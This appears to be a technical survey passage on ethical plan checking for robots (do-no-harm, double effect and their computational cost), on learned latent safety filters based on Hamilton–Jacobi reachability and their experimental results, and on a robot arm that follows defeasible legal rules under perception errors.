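Do-no-harm is more lenient than a plan check that puts every state with a hurt toddler in the failure set. If she had already bumped her head and nothing the robot did could change that, the plan check would reject every plan, while do-no-harm would not reject a plan because of that injury. A plan to do nothing always passes do-no-harm, because it has no steps to leave out. The principle therefore suits a duty not to cause an outcome.

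Checking a duty to prevent an outcome requires the Asimovian principle. If the toddler were already in the hall with the gate open, the robot would have to close it if it could. Any plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm, but sometimes no plan passes. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Either choice leads to death that the other would avoid, so both fail, and the robot needs another rule for cases where it will breach a duty whatever it does.

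Do-no-instrumental-harm forbids harm only when it is a means to the goal. A fact counts as a means if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's steps would leave part of the goal unachieved. In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues use an example to show why the test has to depend on what would have happened otherwise. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. An earlier definition by other researchers was based on the order of the steps, so it counted Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice getting hers, even though she would still get her tea without it.

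The toddler's fall does not help to empty the playroom, so the stair-gate plan passes this test. Household accidents rarely serve anyone's purpose, so the principle is a poor safeguard against them.

Double effect requires that no action is bad in itself, that the goal includes something good and nothing bad, that no harm is a means to the goal, and that the final state has a positive total value. The stair-gate plan fails only the last condition.

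### Why the robot has to leave out combinations of steps

Suppose the robot also opens the cellar door, which the toddler can reach from both the playroom and the hall. She will fall down the cellar steps if she doesn't fall down the stairs first. The fall now happens at time 4, after all three steps of the plan.

| Steps left out | Does the toddler fall? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Opening the gate | Yes, down the cellar steps |
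| Opening the cellar door | Yes, down the stairs |
| Calling her | Yes, down the cellar steps |
| Opening the gate and calling her | Yes, down the cellar steps |
| Opening the gate and opening the cellar door | No |
| Opening the cellar door and calling her | No |
| All three | No |

If the test left out only one step at a time, no omission would make any difference, and the plan would pass. Leaving out the whole plan reveals the harm here, but not in every case. Suppose the gate is already open and the toddler already in the hall, and the robot closes the gate and then reopens it. She falls if the robot carries out the whole plan or does nothing, but not if it leaves out only the reopening. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb would allow the reopening, because the gate was open at the start. Lindner and colleagues wanted to forbid removing a harm only to bring it back, so their test covers every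 subset of the steps.

Leaving out a step can make a later one impossible. For example, a robot cannot carry laundry through a gate it has not opened. The test skips any step that has become impossible and carries on with the rest. To run the test, the robot needs a world model that predicts what would happen if steps were left out. Statistics about outcomes cannot supply these predictions on their own, as *Counterfactual harm* (2022) points out for medical treatment.

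The skipping rule can make the test miss a harm. In *Moral Planning*, a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, Benninger (2018) tested do-no-harm in a game where a player pushes crates around a grid. In one example, a crate stands on a railway track and the player plans to push a different crate. If the player left out the first move, the remaining moves should push the crate on the track out of the way and prevent a crash. But the model defined each move by its starting square and destination. Without the first move, none of the later ones applied, so the test skipped them all and wrongly passed the plan. Redefining the moves as directions fixed this, but preparing the problem then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07.

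The corrected verdict is odd too. The crate was on the track from the start, and the plan never touches it. Doing nothing would lead to the same crash and would be permissible, yet the plan fails do-no-harm because leaving out some of its steps would have cleared the track by luck. In cases like this, do-no-harm forbids more than causing harm.

### What the checks cost

A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ subsets of steps, so a ten-step plan has 1,024 and a thirty-step plan has 1,073,741,824. At a millisecond per subset, checking them all takes about a second for the ten-step plan and more than 12 days for the thirty-step plan. Lindner and colleagues proved that the six principles fall into three levels of difficulty.

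The deontological check takes polynomial time, since the robot only has to look up the value of each action.

Checking a plan against do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. Such problems have a short proof whenever the answer is "no", but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. For do-no-harm, the proof is a set of steps whose omission prevents a harm, and one simulation can confirm it. To show that the problem is as hard as any in its class, Lindner and colleagues translate a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. The plan has a separate step to set each variable to true, and leaving out that step makes the variable false. Later steps remove a harm if all the conditions hold, and a final step brings it back. The robot can avoid the harm only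 by leaving out the final step and a set of earlier steps whose omission gives values that satisfy every condition.

The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, which means they need only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. They are as hard as planning itself because they compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done. The proof for the utilitarian check takes any planning problem and adds two actions, each worth one point. The first is always available, but the second is available only once the robot has solved the original problem. Taking the first action and stopping is therefore the best plan only if the original problem has no solution.

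These results describe the worst case. In Benninger's experiments, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution in a few milliseconds, but that solution killed a cat. The shortest harmless solution had 22 steps, and a version of the planner that applied the do-no-harm test only to finished plans found it in less than a second. When Benninger added a train crash that nobody could prevent, the same version needed about 14 minutes.

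The extra time was spent confirming that the robot was not to blame. A plan whose final state contains no harm passes at once, and a harmful plan usually fails quickly because the test starts by comparing it with doing nothing. But if a harm would have happened anyway, the test has to try leaving out each of the 4,194,304 subsets of the 22 steps to confirm that no omission prevents it. A robot with half a second to decide could therefore treat any plan it has not finished checking as forbidden. That is reasonable if the robot can safely wait, but not if waiting is dangerous, such as when it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

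*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that takes less computation but misses some harms the original test catches. It counts a harm as caused by the plan if the harm holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. An ordinary planner can enforce this with one extra marker per harm, without checking subsets of the plan's steps. But the toddler's fall is an effect of the event, not of opening the gate or calling her, so the stair-gate plan would pass.

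### Harm that is gone by the end

If first aid heals the toddler before the plan ends, the final state contains no harm, so the plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the designer to add a fact such as "the toddler has fallen", which becomes true when the toddler falls and stays true from then on.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, instead attach values to the whole history of a plan, using a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In their example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive, and to arrive without delay.

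| Situation | Rank of the goals | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | Below both values | Asks |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | Between the two values | Sounds the horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | Between the two values | Asks |

If the goals ranked above both values, the robot would sound the horn even beside the theatre, so Grandi and colleagues advise against allowing that ranking. Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, because the robot can simulate both and check which values each satisfies. Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

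In this example, checking only the final state would work as well, because nothing the robot does later can undo a delay, an annoyance or a danger. Checking a rule such as "in cold weather, close outside doors immediately after opening them" does require the history, as would checking a rule that the stair gate must never be open while the toddler is in the hall. The stair-gate plan breaks that second rule at time 2, so the robot could reject the plan without predicting the fall. But the designer would have to think of the danger beforehand, and Grandi and colleagues' model has no exogenous events through which the robot could discover a danger the designer had missed.

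### Where the values come from

Every principle except the deontological one depends on which facts the designer marks as good or bad, and utilitarianism and double effect also depend on the values the designer assigns to them. If an empty playroom were worth 11 instead of 1, the stair-gate plan would have a total value of 1 and pass the double-effect test, even though the toddler would still fall.

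Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) suggest applying several principles at once. A plan that passes more of them may be acceptable to more people, and when the principles conflict, the robot can pause and ask. The stair-gate plan passes two principles and fails four, so the robot would ask a parent before opening the gate.

The parent would then need to know what the objection is. The do-no-harm test already provides an explanation, since the steps whose omission prevents the fall show what to change. Krarup and colleagues generate such explanations automatically and also answer questions like "why A rather than B?" by making a second plan that includes B. In their earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), a care robot is trying to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or lie that its owners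 will scrap it unless he stays healthy. The system explains that the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas begging him is not.

In the 2022 study, participants read a robot's explanation of its verdict on the trolley problem and then predicted its verdict on a related case, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge. Krarup and colleagues analysed the answers of 245 people. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read a deontological or do-no-harm one. Mentioning the alternative explicitly made no significant difference. Both dilemmas involve a single act, so the study does not test whether people would understand an explanation of how several harmless steps combine.

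### When other people's choices come in between

The stair-gate model treats the toddler like the tram, as something that moves at a set time if the conditions are right. That may be fair for a toddler. But suppose the robot leaves the gate closed and only calls her, and her older brother then opens the gate. If the designer lists his action as an event, leaving out the call would prevent the fall, so the plan fails do-no-harm, as it would if a draught had blown the gate open. If the designer does not list it, the plan passes. The model cannot represent the brother's action as his own choice.

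Comparing only the states before and after a plan would be a worse test. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) imagine that a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the tram changes course. Comparing states would attribute that death to the person at the switch, but Lindner and colleagues' test would not, because the victim would be dead whatever that person left out.

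But their test fails when each of two agents does enough to cause the harm alone. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two factories that start production at the same moment and pollute a village's water. Either discharge alone would have made the water unusable. If the test leaves out only one factory's steps, the other's discharge still ruins the water, so both factories' plans pass, although Sarmiento and colleagues count both factories as causes.

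Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three kinds of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if its actions guarantee that outcome whatever the others do, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome given what the others did. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, none of them is responsible in either sense. But each is contributively responsible, because he belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have done so without him.

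Before acting, none of the men knows what the others will do. Parker and colleagues say that an agent anticipates responsibility if it would be responsible under at least one possible combination of the others' actions. If one of the other men didn't push, a man's own push would decide whether the car goes over. So each man, like each factory controller, anticipates passive responsibility. A robot can apply this by checking what leaving out its own steps would change under every possible behaviour of the people around it, instead of under one fixed list of events. Deciding whether a given plan carries such a risk is NP-complete.

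This makes the robot very cautious. The brother might open the gate, so calling the toddler into the hall always carries some anticipated responsibility, and so does almost anything else the robot does near a person. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more natural to count only outcomes that are reasonably likely, but their model contains no probabilities. Under Hutler and colleagues' standard of reasonable foreseeability, the robot could call the toddler if the brother is twelve and reliable, but not if he is four, which is roughly what a parent would decide.

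### If duties concern acts and not results

Some people would accept the deontological verdict because they think duties apply only to an agent's actions, not to the results. On this view, a robot that opens a gate and calls a child has done nothing wrong, and the fall is an accident.

For some duties, such as not lying to Frank, a list of forbidden acts is enough. Most people would say that calling a toddler towards an open stair gate is itself careless. But if the designer adds that act to the list, the robot has to work out whether the gate will be open when it calls, which depends on its earlier steps. The designer also has to foresee the fall to know that the act belongs on the list, so the designer predicts the fall instead of the robot. A duty to deliver medicine by 18:00 doesn't fit the view, because no list of forbidden acts can ensure that the medicine arrives.

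Some theories that judge acts also consider consequences. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that Kant's rule against using people merely as means requires an agent to know what its acts bring about. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) accordingly formalise the rule in terms of how actions causally affect people.

A robot may need to look ahead even when its rules only forbid certain acts. Suppose a care robot must never lie or break a promise, and Frank asks it to promise not to tell his doctor that he has stopped taking his pills. Making the promise breaks neither rule. If the doctor then asks whether Frank is taking them, the robot can refuse to answer. But if its designer has also forbidden it to withhold medical information from the doctor, every possible response breaks a rule. The robot could have avoided this only by predicting the doctor's question before it promised.

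## Latent safety filters: recognising when failure can no longer be avoided

A robot's momentum, like its promises, can leave it with no permissible options. Suppose a cart is rolling at 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, and the person is 1.5 metres away. Over the next 0.1 seconds the cart moves about 20 cm and touches nobody, so carrying on passes a one-step check. But even if the cart brakes fully from now on, it will hit the person in one second, at 1 m/s.

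The outcome is worse if the cart brakes only when the one-step check predicts a collision. The check covers 20 cm of travel, so the cart starts braking only when the person is 20 cm away, and it hits them at 1.9 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

The failure set F contains only the states in which the cart has already hit the person. The unrecoverable states are those where the remaining distance is shorter than the stopping distance. Stopping distance depends on speed, so a fixed safety distance describes these states badly. A ban on coming within 2 metres of anyone would suit this cart at 2 m/s, but it would also halt a cart at 0.2 m/s, which needs only 2 cm to stop.

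### The safety Bellman equation

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses the failure set to calculate which states are unrecoverable. The designer first supplies a margin function l(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the cart, l is the distance to the person, and is negative beyond the point where the person stands.

A run is only as safe as its worst moment, so the method scores a whole run by its lowest margin. The safety value V(s) is the best score that any way of acting can achieve from state s:

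V(s) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ)]

The worst moment of a run is either now or later. If it is now, the score is l(s), and the robot can't change that. If it is later, the score depends on the next state, which the robot can choose through its action. This gives the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

Here f is the world model and a is any action available to the robot. The "max" selects the best action, and the "min" retains the worst value along the trajectory, so an earlier failure still counts even if the robot ends in a safe state. If V(s) is negative, the robot will reach the failure set whatever it does.

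For the cart, V is the distance to the person minus the stopping distance, or 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The equation gives the same answer:

| Next 0.1 s | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 1.305 m | 1.9 m/s | −0.5 |
| No braking | 1.3 m | 2 m/s | −0.7 |

The present margin is 1.5 and the better of the two next values is −0.5, so V = min{1.5, −0.5} = −0.5. Even with full braking, the cart would not stop until half a metre past the person.

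The equation has no horizon because the value of the next state already includes everything that can follow from it. To solve it, a program starts with V = l, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats this until the values stop changing. After k rounds, V covers k steps, and once the values have settled, looking further ahead would not change them. With 100 distances, 50 speeds and 3 actions, each round takes 15,000 predictions. The program never has to list whole plans, of which there are about 3.5 billion at a length of 20 actions.

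The person may also move. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the calculation as a game between the robot and a disturbance that works against it. A state counts as lost if some disturbance leads to failure despite the robot's best effort. Suppose the person can walk towards the cart at up to 1 m/s, and contact counts as a failure only while the cart is moving. The person can cover 2 metres in the 2 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the cart needs 4 metres instead of 2.

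### How the filter overrides the task controller

A safety filter sits between the robot's task controller and its motors. It uses V to test each action a that the controller proposes:

if V(f(s, a)) > ε, carry out a; otherwise, carry out the action with the highest V(f(s, a))

In theory ε can be 0, but designers usually choose a small positive number to allow for numerical errors and delays. The safe policy always takes the action with the highest value. With an exact value function, a robot that starts in a recoverable state and follows this policy never reaches the failure set, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes.

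If the person were 3 metres away, V would be 1, and the filter would let the cart roll on for almost another metre before braking. Like a control barrier function, the filter predicts only one step while the robot is running. It also works with any controller, including a person with a joystick.

### Replacing the equations with camera images

The cart's world model and margin function are each a one-line formula. Nobody can write such formulas for an open bag of sweets, because a spill depends on how the bag bends and the sweets slide. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learned every part of the filter from recordings.

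An encoder compresses each camera image, together with readings from the robot's own sensors, into a list of numbers called a latent state, z. A transition model replaces f, and a failure classifier replaces the margin function. The classifier learns from labelled images to give a negative number for a failure and a positive one otherwise. Labelling was fairly quick because a person only had to mark the first frame in each recording where sweets had spilled. The lead author labelled 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours.

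A reinforcement learning program then learns V and the safe policy inside the world model. It encodes a randomly chosen recorded image, simulates what follows and adjusts V to fit the Bellman equation. In the car experiment described below, each simulation ended after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the recordings. The robot does not have to spill anything more during this training, but the recordings must already include some spills, because the filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict.

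Learning also requires a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over a of V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted next state. The discount makes repeated updates settle on a single answer, but it also reintroduces a horizon. Suppose the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. The value n steps before the failure is 1 − 2γⁿ. With Nakamura and colleagues' γ of 0.9999, the value is positive when the failure is more than 6,931 steps away, or nearly eight minutes at the robot arm's 15 steps per second. That is long enough to foresee a spill, but not food spoiling hours after a robot has broken the freezer.

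If the transition model predicts several possible next states, the method averages their values. An action with a 5% chance of leading to a state with value −1 and a 95% chance of leading to one with value +1 would average 0.9 and pass a threshold of 0.3. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could use the lowest value from several samples instead.

### A car, a stack of clutter and a bag of sweets

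The first experiment used a simulated car because its unrecoverable states can be calculated exactly. The car always drives at 1 m/s and its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so it can't avoid the round obstacle if it gets too close while facing it. The filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives. Nakamura and colleagues compared it with a filter trained in the same way but given the car's true position, equations of motion and failure set.

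The camera-based filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, against 0.987 for the other filter. The F1 score combines the share of states classified as safe that really are safe with the share of safe states that the filter classifies as safe, and a perfect score is 1. The camera-based filter made the dangerous mistake of classifying an unsafe state as safe less often, for 1.4% of unsafe states against 5% for the other filter, but it rejected more safe states. Its safe policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions where this was possible, against 246 for the other filter's policy.

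In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one sequence that ended with both red blocks on the table, the classifier detected a failure only at the last step, step 28. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Nakamura and colleagues then ran each method from 50 starting positions:

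| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task controller with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk-based filter used the same world model and classifier but learned the discounted risk of a failure instead of the worst future margin. Tightening its threshold mostly kept the arm from doing its task. The latent safety filter prevented more failures and interfered less with the task, though it still let the arm topple a block in one run out of five.

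The third experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. To get a controller that spills, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. On an unsealed bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, this fell to 4 of 15. Three of those four runs lost only one sweet, whereas the unfiltered controller often lost about 85% of the bag. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

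The 63.6% figure is based on only 15 runs per condition and on a controller designed to fail. The tests with changed bags and surroundings show more about what the filter had learned. It still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two of the three varieties of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. In one of these cases, the filter began to override the controller before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bag but that the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

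### When the simulation leaves the training data

A learned world model's errors can make danger look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that never appeared in the training data. The world model has not learned to represent such a state, so in its next prediction the car has jumped to a safe place. The value function learns from this rollout that entering the region is harmless.

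The UNISafe version of the filter trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much they disagree about the next latent state. High disagreement suggests that the data did not cover the situation. UNISafe adds all such states to the failure set and then solves the Bellman equation as before, so the robot also avoids states from which it would inevitably reach unfamiliar ones. UNISafe uses held-out recordings to set the disagreement limit so that ordinary movements rarely exceed it.

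Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

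UNISafe avoided a third of the original filter's failures, but it overrode the controller five times as often. The last version had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

Disagreement between predictors is a useful warning only if they disagree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors kept agreeing until the car crashed. The filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, which checks whether the value function is consistent with its later estimates, also failed to detect the change because those estimates came from the same wrong world model.

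Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. Their filter considers a wider range of next states when recent errors are larger, and it uses the lowest value in that range. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were ten steps out of date, their filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the other filters. The method needs about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 18, which is still fast enough for 15 steps per second. But it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it would not help if the first error caused the accident.

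Some dangers don't show up on camera. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested whether a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate would lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had a thermal camera succeeded every time. In another test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera-based model could recognise a spill once it had happened, but it had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. It could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper almost eliminated these errors. Using thermal images during training also improved the camera-only wax filter, although it made the filter more cautious.

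### Changing the rule without retraining

The original filter has one failure set built in, so a new rule requires a new value function. A household robot might have to keep crumbs off one part of a table today and sweep them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, and defines the failure set as all states that resemble this picture closely enough. During training, any recorded image can serve as the rule, and V learns to take the picture as a second input.

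In the car test, AnySafe had an F1 score of 0.971 across 50 different rules, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained on one fixed rule. On a real table, it recognised a forbidden region, lying between two that fixed filters had learned, which the fixed filters all missed. However, the picture must resemble something in the training data, and Agrawal and colleagues had to teach the system what kind of resemblance matters, which for sweeping was the position of the objects.

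People would usually rather state a rule in words. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". In a simulated task of moving a block, it reduced the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46%, but the share in which the block reached its goal fell from 100% to 40%. When a controller steered the arm towards an object, naming that object in the instruction reduced the share of runs in which the arm touched it from 74% to 26%. For objects that the filter had not seen in training, naming them reduced this share only from 60% to 52%.

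Tabbara and colleagues identified failures from distances in the simulator. They also tested whether vision-language models could recognise a failure from an image and a written rule, which would remove the need for both formulas and labels. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures, so a filter built on its answers would treat almost half of the failures as safe.

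### How much needless caution a latent state forces

If the encoder gives a safe situation and an unsafe one the same latent state, the filter has to allow both or refuse both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian quantify this as overlap in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They sort recorded moves into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe moves whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

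Suppose a cell contains nine safe moves and one unsafe move. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe move only by refusing all ten. To accept no unsafe move in the data, such a filter must therefore refuse every safe move that shares a cell with an unsafe one.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. They set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe moves:

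| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe moves refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| In training the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| In a separate encoder just for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Nakamura and colleagues used the first design for the bag of sweets. It did badly in the maze because its encoder had learned only to support prediction and planning, and left out the block. Mootz and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, and its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, and the share of runs that ended against a wall fell from 37% to 6%.

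The overlap is only a rough guide to how a real filter will behave. The trained classifiers can distinguish moves within a cell, which is why the first one refused 30% of safe moves rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on the number of cells, although the separate encoder had by far the lowest at every setting tested. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

### Which duties fit a failure set

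A duty to avoid an outcome fits a latent safety filter directly if someone can define or label the bad states. A ban on an act also fits if the state includes a record of the act, such as "the robot has lied".

As with the plan check, the filter can handle deadlines if the state includes a clock. For the robot that vacuums before delivering medicine, V would turn negative when the delivery becomes impossible. But a latent state made from camera images might not contain the time or the battery charge, and then the value function could not learn when that happens.

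A filter of this kind can't enforce a duty that has no deadline. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must eventually move from place 0 to place 1 and can do so in a single step. If it stays at 0, it can still fulfil the duty at the next step, so its value never falls and the filter never intervenes. The robot can wait forever without reaching a state that counts as a failure. The paper proves that a filter can guarantee such a task if every "eventually" has a time limit. It also reports a flight test in which a small drone had to avoid obstacles and complete a series of tasks. With a filter for safety alone, the drone avoided harm but did not complete the tasks.

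The filter can cover a duty to prevent harm if the failure set includes every state in which the person is hurt, whoever causes the harm. V then indicates whether the robot can still step in. But a filter that intervenes as little as possible would let the robot keep vacuuming until the last moment it could still reach a toddler near the stairs. If the robot even slightly underestimates the toddler's speed, it will get there too late. A robot that allows for everything a toddler might do, however, might never be able to start vacuuming.

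The value function V is of little use for contrary-to-duty obligations, such as picking up sweets after spilling them. V measures the worst moment still to come, and as long as some sweets remain on the table, the next moment is a failure whatever the robot does. Picking up the first sweet therefore doesn't improve V, so the robot needs a separate goal for cleaning up.

A set of states also cannot express Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's do-no-harm principle, which depends on what caused the harm. If a toddler has a bump on the head, the state is the same whether she fell by herself or the robot knocked her over. The designer could add a record of who caused the injury to the state, but the robot would first have to run the do-no-harm test to fill it in.

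## A robot arm under legal rules: how prediction errors affect compliance

A safety filter treats a rule as a fixed set of bad states, but laws usually have exceptions, such as letting an ambulance pass a red light, and specify what people must do after a violation. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm rules of this kind and measured how often its mistakes about the world led it to break them.

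The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide, from one cell to the opposite cell. The centre cell is off limits. Early in each run a sign turns yellow, and the arm must first take the cube to a yellow cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving.

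### A ban, an exception and a duty to repair

Waldner and colleagues wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic can express what is obligatory (O) or permitted (P). "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Three of the rules show how this works:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cube ⇒ O ¬in_cell(4) | The cube must stay out of cell 4, the centre |
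| sign(green) ⇒ P in_cell(4) | If the sign is green, the cube may be in cell 4 |
| cube ⇒ O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4) | The cube must stay out of cell 4, and if it is there, it must leave |

A separate list ranks the green-sign rule above the other two. When the sign is green, the ban and the permission both apply, and the permission takes precedence. A legislator can therefore add an exception without rewriting the ban.

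The last rule contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) notes that laws often specify what someone must do after breaking them. The symbol ⊗ puts the duties in order, so the duty to leave takes effect only once the facts show that the cube is in cell 4. The arm then makes the nearest legal cell its new goal.

Simpler logics have trouble with such duties, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Suppose the cube ought to stay out of the centre, and it ought to be the case that if the cube stays out, the arm makes no exit push. Suppose also that if the cube is in the centre, the arm ought to make an exit push, and that the cube is there. Standard deontic logic treats a duty as whatever holds in every ideal world. In every ideal world the cube is outside and the arm makes no exit push, so the arm has a duty not to push.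 But because the cube is actually inside, the arm also has a duty to push. According to *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), researchers have suggested many complex solutions over the past 50 years. The ⊗ chain avoids the contradiction by making the exit push a second-best duty, which arises only after a breach of the first.

### Ignoring, obeying and pricing the law

Before each push, the arm simulates many plans of up to three pushes. It has a camera image but no direct reading of the cube's position. A learned world model predicts a compressed version of the next image, and small trained programs called probes extract the cube's position and the sign's colour from that prediction. The rules then apply to these facts. The arm carries out only the first push of the best plan, then takes a new image and plans again.

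Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that differ only in how they treat a predicted violation. The ignoring agent picks the plan that ends with the cube closest to its goal. The obeying agent discards any push that it predicts will put the cube in an illegal position. The penalizing agent adds 6.7 cm to a plan's final distance for each violation, so it will cross the centre if that brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to its goal.

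Each agent made 400 runs. The ignoring agent reached the goal in 99.8% of them but complied with the law in only about 11%. The pricing agent reached the goal in 95.8% and kept the cube out of the centre in 44.8%. The obeying agent complied in 64.7% and reached the goal in 66.2%. It reached the goal less often because a violation turns the sign red, and an obedient arm then stops for good. The pricing agent obeyed the duty to stop in only 38% of the decisions where that duty applied.

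The obeying agent responded to the sign. When it could move the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions if the centre was forbidden and 53.5% if the centre was permitted.

### When the facts are wrong

The agent was designed to discard every illegal push, but it complied in only 64.7% of runs. To find out why, Waldner and colleagues gave the same planner the cube's true position from the simulator. This "oracle" complied in 93% of runs, and they attribute the 28.3-percentage-point difference to errors in the learned perception.

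Across all pushes by the three agents, the predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average. The median error was 1.9 cm, but one push in ten was off by more than 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, and one in a hundred by more than 19 cm. A cube in the middle of a cell has about 2.2 cm to spare on each side, so an average error can leave part of it in the next cell. The logic then produces a valid conclusion from a false fact. Waldner and colleagues call this the grounding isomorphism gap. In legal computing, "isomorphism" means a close match between a law's text and its encoded version. Grounding is the step from the physical world to the facts that the rules use.

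A safety margin closes much of this gap. When the obeying agent treated the cube as 4 cm larger than it was, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and more runs reached the goal. But the margin cannot be made large enough to cover the worst errors, because no point on the grid is more than 18.8 cm from the centre cell, and a 19 cm margin would leave no permitted position for the cube. Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set bounds on future ones, but did not test it here.

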